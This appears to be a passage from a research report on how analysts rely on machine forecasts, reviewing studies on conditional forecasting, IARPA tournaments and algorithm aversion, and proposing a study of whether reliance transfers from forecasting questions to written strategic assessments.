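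CSET's *crowd performance analysis* reports that the crowd's accuracy was encouraging on the first 16 of these questions to resolve. But CSET's *crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results* warns that the sample was small and that some forecasters may have seen data from the period they were predicting. These results don't show whether the figures were good indicators of the scenarios. People can still argue about which scenario came closest, even though 2025 is over, because the scenarios had no resolution rules.

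Foretell also used conditional questions, which ask for a forecast on the assumption that something else happens. Before the 2020 election, it asked what share of those visas would go to Chinese nationals if Trump won, and separately if Biden won. A policymaker could compare the two forecasts to see how much the crowd thought the election mattered for that share. Researchers could score only one of the forecasts, because only one candidate could win. The difference between them also does not necessarily measure the effect of the winner's policies, because other things that affect visas may differ between a world where Trump wins and one where Biden wins.

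### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional forecasts to choose the indicators. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) examines whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, a question that nobody can usefully wait to score. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking for events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by a certain year and would substantially change the interviewee's answer to the extinction question. A conditional tree diagrams such events and shows how much each would change the probability of the final outcome.

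Question writers then turned the suggestions into 75 resolvable questions. For each draft, they thought of ways it could resolve yes without the expert's event really happening, and ways it could resolve no even if the event did happen. The same exercise would have caught most of the cases in the table about Country X.

Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the extinction risk would change if it did or did not happen. From these answers, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which is the average change in belief that its answer should produce. A question about an almost impossible event has little value, even if the event would be decisive, because the forecaster will almost certainly learn only that it did not happen.

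Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). Nine of the 13 interview questions in the full comparison were more informative than any of the ten popular ones.

This is promising evidence for the method, but the popular questions were a weak standard of comparison. People had chosen to answer them because they were interesting in themselves, and nobody had designed them as indicators. The results also depend on eight people's predictions of how their own opinions would change. Those predictions may be wrong, and researchers can't begin to check them until the questions resolve.

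Even the best question would remove only about 6 percent of the forecasters' uncertainty, and the best popular one about 0.3 percent. For comparison, the question about the reservist call-up would reduce the analyst's expected Brier score on her judgment by about 9 percent, from 0.25 to 0.227. Indicators this weak are useful only when many are combined, and experts and superforecasters partly disagreed about which ones to use. The superforecasters cared more about concrete harms, while the experts gave more weight to what AI systems could do and whether developers had made them safe.

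The method also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and possibly using language models for some of the work. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a 13-stage system in which language models turn research papers into yes/no questions and forecast the answers. Such a system could write questions about intelligence reports with less human effort, but someone would still need to check whether the answers would change an analyst's mind.

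### Did IARPA ask the wrong questions?

In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Turan, Hickman and Barrett (2024) argue that IARPA's tournaments favored questions that were easy to write and resolve over questions more relevant to policy. The organizers needed many questions in a short time to measure how accurate crowds were. Turan and colleagues support forecasting, and Hickman also worked on the conditional trees study. They want the Director of National Intelligence to start a new program in which the officials who will use the forecasts help write the questions.

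Steven Rieber, who managed ACE for IARPA, acknowledges the difficulty in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. His example is an official assessment that "friction" will grow as China increases its military activity around Taiwan. Policymakers understand and care about that prediction, but nobody can score it as written. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning ACE team, now writes clusters of questions with its clients to get around this problem.

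The intelligence agencies chose ACE's questions for the first two years, and political scientists on Tetlock's team wrote them from the third. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) count more than 200 questions from the first two years, on subjects from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan and changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. The agencies' role is one defense of ACE because it shows that the subjects mattered to them, but it doesn't show that any answer would have changed a decision. The agencies could also choose only questions that IARPA was able to score.

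Tetlock concedes much of the criticism. He denies that the questions were poor, but says the tournaments gave nobody an incentive to write better ones. He repeats the critics' comparison with a drunk who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there.

A better defense is that vague forecasts have never been tested. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10 to 90 percent, and that a forecaster whose prediction fails can always say that the event nearly happened or will still happen. The disagreements of 50 points or more among readers of the same intelligence report support this. An official may find such a report more relevant than a question about bond yields, but two officials can read it and form opposite expectations.

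The criticism applies more to HFC, where nearly half of the questions came from data series, than to ACE, whose questions covered Assad's fall and a Syrian civil war. For a study of reliance, the reasonable compromise is to start from judgments that analysts have written, and to have those analysts approve each indicator and state what its answer would imply before anyone sees a machine forecast.

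## Testing whether reliance carries over to strategic judgments

Researchers who measure reliance on forecasting questions usually hope to learn something about analysts' ordinary work. That depends on transfer, meaning that how people rely on a machine for forecasting questions predicts how they rely on it for strategic judgments. Someone who claims transfer could mean any of three things:

- Same average: people give the machine as much weight on strategic judgments as on forecasting questions.
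- Same ranking: the people who rely on it most for one also rely on it most for the other.
- Same response: a change in conditions, such as a training course, alters reliance on both in the same way.

Average reliance, the response to training, and the ranking of analysts by reliance can each carry over to strategic judgments without the others. Suppose analysts give a machine an average weight of 0.15 on forecasting questions and 0.40 on strategic judgments, and a training course adds 0.10 to both. The averages differ, but the response to training is the same. Or suppose the average is 0.30 on both, but the analysts who copy the machine's forecasts are the ones who ignore its opinions on strategy. Then the averages match, but the ranking of analysts is reversed.

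Which claim matters depends on how an agency wants to use the results. To estimate how far its reports already depend on a machine, it needs average reliance to match between forecasting questions and strategic judgments. If it wants to use a forecasting test to find analysts who defer too much, it needs the analysts' rankings to match across the two tasks. To choose between two training courses, it needs only the responses to training to match, so a study of forecasting questions could help even if its average weight is misleading.

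The claims also need different evidence. Comparing averages requires measuring reliance in the same units on both tasks. Comparing rankings requires testing the same people on both. Comparing responses requires assigning the change at random on both tasks, though different people could do each one. The researcher should also decide in advance what counts as the same response. If training raises the weight from 0.15 to 0.30 on forecasting questions and from 0.40 to 0.55 on strategic judgments, it adds 0.15 to both but doubles only the weight on forecasting questions.

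Comparing rankings has a further difficulty. If a person's reliance varies a lot from question to question, a short test will rank people badly, and the two rankings will disagree even if people's underlying habits are identical. The correlation that a researcher can expect to see is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

where a measure's reliability is how strongly it would correlate with a repeat of itself. If the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, a perfect correlation would show up as only 0.55.

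None of the experiments discussed below measured the same people on both forecasting questions and strategic judgments, so they can't test whether the ranking is the same. They provide only indirect evidence for or against the other two claims, by showing how particular differences between tasks affect reliance.

| | Forecasting question | Strategic judgment | Likely effect on reliance for the judgment |
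|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Known within months | Often never known | Up or down, depending on how people get the advice |
| Difficulty | Hard, with a clear right answer | Hard, and seems to need intuition | Difficulty raises it, subjectivity lowers it |
| Machine's contribution | A probability | A drafted argument | Up, if the draft comes first |
| Who judges the work | A scoring rule | Editors and reviewers | Up or down |
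| Information the machine lacks | Usually little | Classified reporting | Down |

### Seeing the machine's mistakes

People who answer forecasting questions eventually find out how well the machine did. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested how this affects their willingness to use it. In one of its five studies, 361 people predicted how MBA students had ranked in their class. A random quarter went straight to the main task. The rest first went through 15 students, learning each one's true rank and seeing how their own forecasts, a statistical model's, or both had done. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

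Seeing the model's results lowered people's confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, and they chose it much less often. This cost them money, because the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. Seeing their own results had no clear effect on their confidence in themselves. Across the five studies, people who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83 percent of them had seen it do better.

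Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because participants had read that it was sophisticated and built by thoughtful analysts, and its forecasts turned out to be off by about 22 percentiles. But the participants' own forecasts were off by about 27 percentiles.

When Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between two forecasters, people were less likely to choose the machine after seeing it err. This suggests that analysts would rely on a machine more for strategic judgments, because they would seldom see it fail. However, in studies that offered a time-series forecast as advice, feedback increased reliance on the forecast. When Harvey and De Baets had people choose between time-series forecasts instead, the results agreed with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. So the effect of seeing outcomes seems to depend on whether people are choosing a forecaster or taking advice.

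An analyst may have to choose whether to consult the machine at all, or she may receive its opinion as advice along with the rest of her reading. A lack of outcomes should make her rely on the machine more when she is choosing and less when she is taking advice.

The forecasts in *Algorithm Aversion* were about students and airline passengers. The closest geopolitical evidence is from HFC, where Abeliuk and colleagues found that people gave the machine less weight after it had done badly. The effect was small, and the study had no comparison group that didn't see the outcomes, so it doesn't show what people would have done without that feedback.

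### Hard questions and subjective ones

People tend to take more advice when a task is hard, and they may turn to machines in particular. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) tested this in three experiments with 1,500 people. Participants estimated the number of people in a photograph, saw advice, and estimated again. The advice was labelled as either the estimate of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people.

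In the first experiment, labeling the advice as coming from an algorithm raised the weight people gave it by 0.108. The label added a further 0.036 on hard photographs, and this increase was almost the same in the other two experiments. But people also gave about 0.15 more weight to advice on hard photographs whether or not it carried the algorithm label. Most of the extra reliance on hard photographs therefore did not depend on the label.

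The third experiment also included bad advice, which was double the true number. Overall, people gave bad advice about 0.11 less weight than good advice if they thought it came from a crowd, and 0.14 less if they thought it came from an algorithm. They seem to have lost this ability to tell good advice from bad when the photographs were hard. The published interaction between quality and difficulty is −0.146, which would cancel the difference if it uses the same coding as the other figures. If strategic judgments are like hard photographs, analysts might rely on the machine more and be worse at noticing when it is wrong.

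The effect of difficulty may not carry over even to geopolitical forecasting questions. HFC's volunteers gave the machine slightly less weight on harder questions. But a question counted as hard if other forecasters scored badly on it, and the volunteers may not have realized it was hard when they answered it.

Strategic judgments also seem more subjective. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, describe an experiment in which people could rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Average reliance was 0.41 among people who had read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators and 0.22 among those who had read that feelings and intuition drive prices, though the prediction task was the same. An analyst who thinks that judging a dictator's intentions takes intuition might likewise rely on a machine less for that judgment than for predicting whether he will call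 an election by June.

That gap may have since closed. When participants first read about algorithms that make art and music and understand emotions, reliance was 0.40 with the objective description and 0.36 with the subjective one. Most people have now seen a chatbot do such things, so they may no longer think intuitive tasks are beyond a machine. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people who evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions did not systematically favor the human answers.

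The subjectivity of a task may also affect which advisor people choose more than it affects how they use the advice. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* notes that people tend to choose humans for subjective tasks and algorithms for objective ones, but that this pattern often disappears or reverses when people receive advice they didn't ask for. It disappeared in Himmelstein and Budescu's experiments on geopolitical questions.

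A loose standard of success could lower reliance for another reason. In a different study in *Algorithm Aversion*, with 206 people, some earned a bonus for getting within 20 percentiles of a student's true rank instead of 5. They became more confident in their own forecasts but not in the model's, and chose the model less often than people with stricter payment rules. An analyst who writes that a regime is "under growing strain" has an even looser standard to meet and may feel little need for help.

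### Three tasks compared

*Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely on Algorithms* (Bogert, 2021) provides the closest comparison across very different tasks. One experiment used the crowd photographs. In another, people wrote a caption and then saw a recommended one. In the third, 353 people read cases based on real court hearings, set bail, saw a recommended amount, and set bail again. In every experiment, some people read that the recommendation came from an algorithm and others that it came from a crowd.

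Pooling the data, Bogert found that people gave advice about 0.2 more weight on photographs and bail than on captions. This is evidence against assuming that average reliance is the same across tasks, although the captions needed an improvised scale. Keeping one's own caption counted as 0, adjusting it as 0.33, writing a new one as 0.66, and taking the recommended one as 1. Counting every change as 1 led to similar conclusions, but both scales are cruder than measuring the distance between two numbers.

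Comparing the label's effect across tasks helps show whether people respond in the same way to a change in conditions. Calling the advice algorithmic added 0.108 to its weight on photographs and 0.029 on bail, and chance could easily explain the 0.029. The difference between these two effects is 0.079, with a standard error of about 0.043, so chance could explain that too. Task type may still matter, as Bogert concludes, and the contrast between photographs and captions is clearer. The label's effect was 0.106 larger on photographs than on captions, or 0.077 larger when Bogert used equal amounts of data from each task.

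The three experiments had different participants, so the results don't show whether someone who follows an algorithm on photographs also follows one on bail. The tasks are also very different from intelligence work. Still, if changing a label can affect people on one task and not on another, researchers shouldn't assume that training will affect forecasts and written assessments equally.

### A draft instead of a probability

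An analyst who sees a machine forecast of 70 percent and does nothing keeps her own forecast, but if she opens a document that already contains the machine's draft and does nothing, she keeps the machine's argument. Laziness therefore lowers her reliance on the machine in the first case and raises it in the second. This difference in defaults could affect reliance more than subjectivity or difficulty does, and it depends mostly on how the office sets up its software.

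In Bogert's caption experiment, people wrote their own caption first, so that caption was the default. Their low reliance is probably weak evidence of how much an analyst would rely on the machine when starting from its text.

She can also accept or reject parts of a draft separately, including its facts, explanations and conclusion. She might accept its account of the army's pay dispute but reject its claim that the army is loyal. The readers in Stastny and Lehner's study may have done something similar when they moved away from a report's forecast.

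Abeliuk and colleagues cite a study that offered people advice at different stages of a task and found that it had less impact during research, when they generated hypotheses, than when they tested them. A machine's draft may therefore influence an analyst more once she has listed the possible explanations and is deciding between them. But a draft that comes before any research could still keep her from thinking of alternatives, and neither a first forecast nor a count of copied sentences would detect this.

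### Reviewers and secret sources

An anonymous forecaster is judged by a scoring rule, while an analyst has to convince colleagues and editors to accept her assessment. If they ask for the evidence behind each claim, she may leave out anything she knows only from the machine. But she may also follow the machine because she thinks they will approve, or because she can put part of the blame on it if she is wrong.

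Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla study this for business managers in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*. They reason that a manager who has to report to someone else may expect that person to value an algorithm's objectivity, in which case learning that the algorithm is accurate would increase her reliance further. They also cite earlier research in which accountability often led to more effort and better decisions, but sometimes to worse ones, because people tried to anticipate what a third party wanted. An agency whose managers are enthusiastic about its new system could therefore see more reliance on it in written work than a forecasting study would predict, and an agency with skeptical managers could see less.

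Classified information should reduce reliance on machine forecasts, especially for strategic judgments. An intercepted message missing from the machine's data may be more useful for judging a leader's intentions than for forecasting next month's exchange rate. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes geopolitics as an algorithm-unfriendly domain for reasons other than secrecy: the data are hard to quantify, and it is often unclear which past cases are comparable.

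In a study that compares public forecasting questions with classified assessments, analysts might rely less on the machine for the assessments only because they noticed that it lacked information. To avoid this, a researcher can write a fictional confidential file for each task and give it to a random half of the analysts, but not to the machine. If the file reduces reliance by the same amount on the forecasting questions and the assessments, people are adjusting for missing information in a general way.

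### Are checking and updating general habits?

One argument that reliance carries over to strategic judgments is that forecasting questions reveal general habits. An analyst who checks where a number came from, asks how often similar events happen, and revises her opinion in small steps might do the same with a written assessment.

HFC offers some support for the idea that reliance carries over. In Abeliuk and colleagues' analysis, people who were more skilled on questions without machine forecasts gave the machine forecasts more weight on questions that had them. But people gave probabilities and received scores on both kinds of question, and strategic judgments lack both features. The evidence also links skill to reliance, rather than reliance on one task to reliance on another.

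Confidence may also influence reliance across tasks. In Bogert's pooled data, people gave advice about 0.09 less weight for each step up a four-point scale of initial confidence. For bail judgments alone, the drop was 0.06. If this relationship also holds for intelligence assessments, a course that made analysts less sure of their first answers could increase their reliance on advice in both tasks. But confidence, though the best single predictor, explained only about 4 percent of the variation in the weights, so other influences could easily outweigh it.

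A second argument is that only scored tasks can provide evidence, so researchers have to assume some transfer or give up. This is partly right, because without outcomes a researcher can't calculate a benchmark weight or show that an analyst would have been more accurate if she had trusted the machine.

But researchers can measure reliance even if nobody ever learns whether the analyst's judgment was right. They can measure how far her opinion moves or how much of a machine's draft she adopts. They can also put deliberate mistakes in the draft, such as a wrong date or a claim that contradicts the analyst's own file, and check whether she corrects them. They can therefore test whether reliance carries over to strategic judgments, rather than assume it does because those judgments can't be scored.

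### Can people learn without outcomes?

The main argument against expecting reliance to carry over is that people can learn how reliable a machine is only when they find out whether it was right. An analyst who uses a machine for forecasting questions can learn over a few months that it is good on elections and poor on coups. She may use it for strategic judgments for ten years without learning where it is reliable. Her reliance would then be based on experience for forecasting questions, but on the machine's reputation, how well it writes, or her office's attitude toward it for strategic judgments.

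The evidence only partly supports this. In *Algorithm Aversion*, most people who saw both sets of results still drew the wrong practical conclusion from them. In HFC, skilled forecasters gave the machine more weight where it was more helpful, but the rest showed little sign of doing so. Seeing outcomes evidently does not guarantee that people learn to rely on a machine well.

People can also learn about a machine without seeing its successes and failures firsthand. In a second experiment, Harvey and De Baets gave people guidance showing how accurate the algorithmic and judgmental forecasts were. This guidance could eliminate the effects of feedback. A manager could give analysts a table with similar information before they read a machine's draft.

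However, that table would contain the machine's record only on forecasting questions. A system can put accurate probabilities on coups, perhaps by following a betting market or learning how rare they are, and still explain poorly why they happen. Much of the purpose of a strategic judgment is to explain why events happen. So even if analysts rely on the machine as much for strategic judgments as for forecasts, they may be wrong to do so, because its skill may not carry over.

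When people can't see outcomes, they can also judge advice by checking it against evidence. People in the photograph experiments could compare the advice with the picture, which is presumably how they noticed that some of it was far too high. An analyst can look up the sources a draft cites and see whether they support it. This works for facts but is much less useful for a claim about what a leader will want in five years, because no document settles it.

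On this evidence, average reliance is unlikely to be the same in both tasks. Task type, the form of the advice and the default all plausibly affect how much people rely on a machine, and some of them push in opposite directions, so matching averages would probably be a coincidence. These experiments don't show whether the ranking would be the same. The same response to a change is most plausible if the change works through something common to both tasks, such as a habit of checking sources, and least plausible if it works by showing people their scores.

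### A study of the same analysts on both tasks

To test all three claims, a researcher could have one group of analysts use one machine for four tasks:

1. Short forecasting questions, which resolve within about three months.
2. Longer forecasting questions, which resolve only after the study ends.
3. Indicator sets, in which analysts forecast several indicator questions and also put a probability on the broader judgment behind them.
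4. A written assessment of a strategic judgment, about a page long, which nobody scores.

The middle tasks help explain any difference between the first and the last. If reliance changes between the short and longer questions, the cause is probably the missing outcomes, since the format is the same. If it changes between the longer questions and the probability for the broader judgment, the cause is more likely that the judgment seems subjective or has no right answer. If it changes only on the written assessment, the cause is probably the draft.

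On the first three tasks, including the broader judgment, analysts give a probability, see the machine's, and answer again. An analyst who says 40 percent, sees the machine's 70, and moves to 52 has moved 12 of the 30 points toward the machine's answer, for a weight of 0.4. The same weight measures reliance on forecasting questions and on judgments nobody can resolve, such as whether an army is "losing its loyalty".

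On the written assessment, analysts write a first version, read the machine's draft and revise. Two coders then break the draft into separate claims and mark which of them appear in each version, without knowing which group the analyst was in. A measure of adoption is

adoption = claims added from the draft / claims in the draft that the first version lacked

Suppose the draft makes 12 claims, the analyst already had 4 of them, and she adds 3 of the other 8. Her adoption is 3/8, or 0.38. She might have added some of these without seeing the draft, since people think of new points when they revise. If a comparison group that revises without the draft adds one of the 8 on average, the adjusted figure is (3 − 1) / (8 − 1), or 0.29.

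The coders should report conclusions, explanations and background facts separately. For a policymaker's purposes, an analyst who copies only the machine's conclusion has relied on it more than one who copies six facts about army pay. Software that counts shared words would miss this difference and any ideas an analyst paraphrased. The coders should also record claims that an analyst removed or reversed after reading the draft.

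Analysts first answer a batch of short questions and write one assessment, to provide a baseline. The researcher then randomly assigns half of the analysts to take a training course on checking machine advice. Independently of that assignment, the researcher randomly selects half of all the analysts to see the outcomes of the short questions as they resolve, along with their own scores and the machine's. The others don't see any of this until the study is over. After about four months of questions, everyone writes a second assessment. Each analyst gets different topics for the indicator sets and the assessments, so that work on one doesn't affect the other.

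Withholding feedback won't work perfectly, because analysts can learn from the news that a president resigned even if nobody tells them whether the machine's forecast was right. At the end, the researcher should ask them which outcomes they knew and what the machine had forecast. The researcher should also include some forecasting questions about statistics that few people follow.

The feedback groups also allow a more precise test of whether the machine's reputation on one task affects how much analysts rely on it in another. If each analyst gets a random selection from a pool of about 200 short questions, some will see the machine do badly by chance. If they then adopt less of its written draft than analysts who saw it do well, its reputation on the short questions is affecting their reliance on the draft. The analysts without feedback provide a check, because an unlucky selection of questions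 should make no difference to them.

Planting a few errors in each draft would show whether the analysts can tell the machine's true claims from its false ones. Suppose they adopt 30 percent of the draft's true new claims and 10 percent of its false ones before training, and 20 percent and 2 percent after it. They rely on the machine less overall, but they have become better at rejecting its mistakes. The researcher must tell the analysts about the errors afterwards and keep the drafts out of real reports.

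### What would count as success or failure?

The researcher needs to fix the thresholds before collecting any data. The ones below are reasonable, but others would be too.

| Claim | Results that support it | Results that refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Same average | The average weights on short questions and on the unscored probability differ by less than 0.10, and the whole confidence interval is inside that margin | The whole interval is outside the margin |
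| Same ranking | The correlation between weight on short questions and adoption on the written task is above 0.7 after correcting for reliability, with an interval that excludes 0.3 | The interval lies entirely below 0.3 |
| Same response | Training changes reliance on both tasks in the same direction, and the effects, in standard deviations, differ by less than a margin set in advance | Training clearly changes reliance on short questions, but the interval for the written task excludes even half that effect |

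A result that fits neither column is inconclusive, even if the difference between the two averages is not statistically significant.

The written task can strictly test every claim except the one that average reliance is the same. Adopting 30 percent of a draft's claims is not equivalent to moving 30 percent of the way toward a forecast, so the table uses the unscored probability for this comparison. The written task would still give a useful warning if analysts barely moved toward the machine's forecasts but adopted nearly everything in its drafts.

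The easiest claim to test is that analysts' ranking by reliance carries over to strategic judgments. If the true correlation is 0.55 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation should be about 0.30, and a study would need about 85 analysts for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Showing that the true correlation is above 0.7 requires more analysts and more than one written assessment from each.

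Comparing the effect of training on the two tasks requires the most people. With 200 analysts, half of them trained, the study has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a training effect of 0.4 standard deviations on one task. Showing that the effect is absent on the other task requires detecting a difference between the two effects, which takes about 400 analysts if people's reliance on one task is unrelated to their reliance on the other. If it is related, fewer analysts are needed, because each person's results on one task help predict their results on the other.

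Few agencies could spare 400 analysts. Since the comparison of responses doesn't require the same people on both tasks, a researcher could first make that comparison with graduate students in international relations and use a smaller group of analysts to test the ranking. If training changed how much the students relied on the machine when answering forecasting questions but not in their written work, an agency would have good reason to test the course on written work before buying it.
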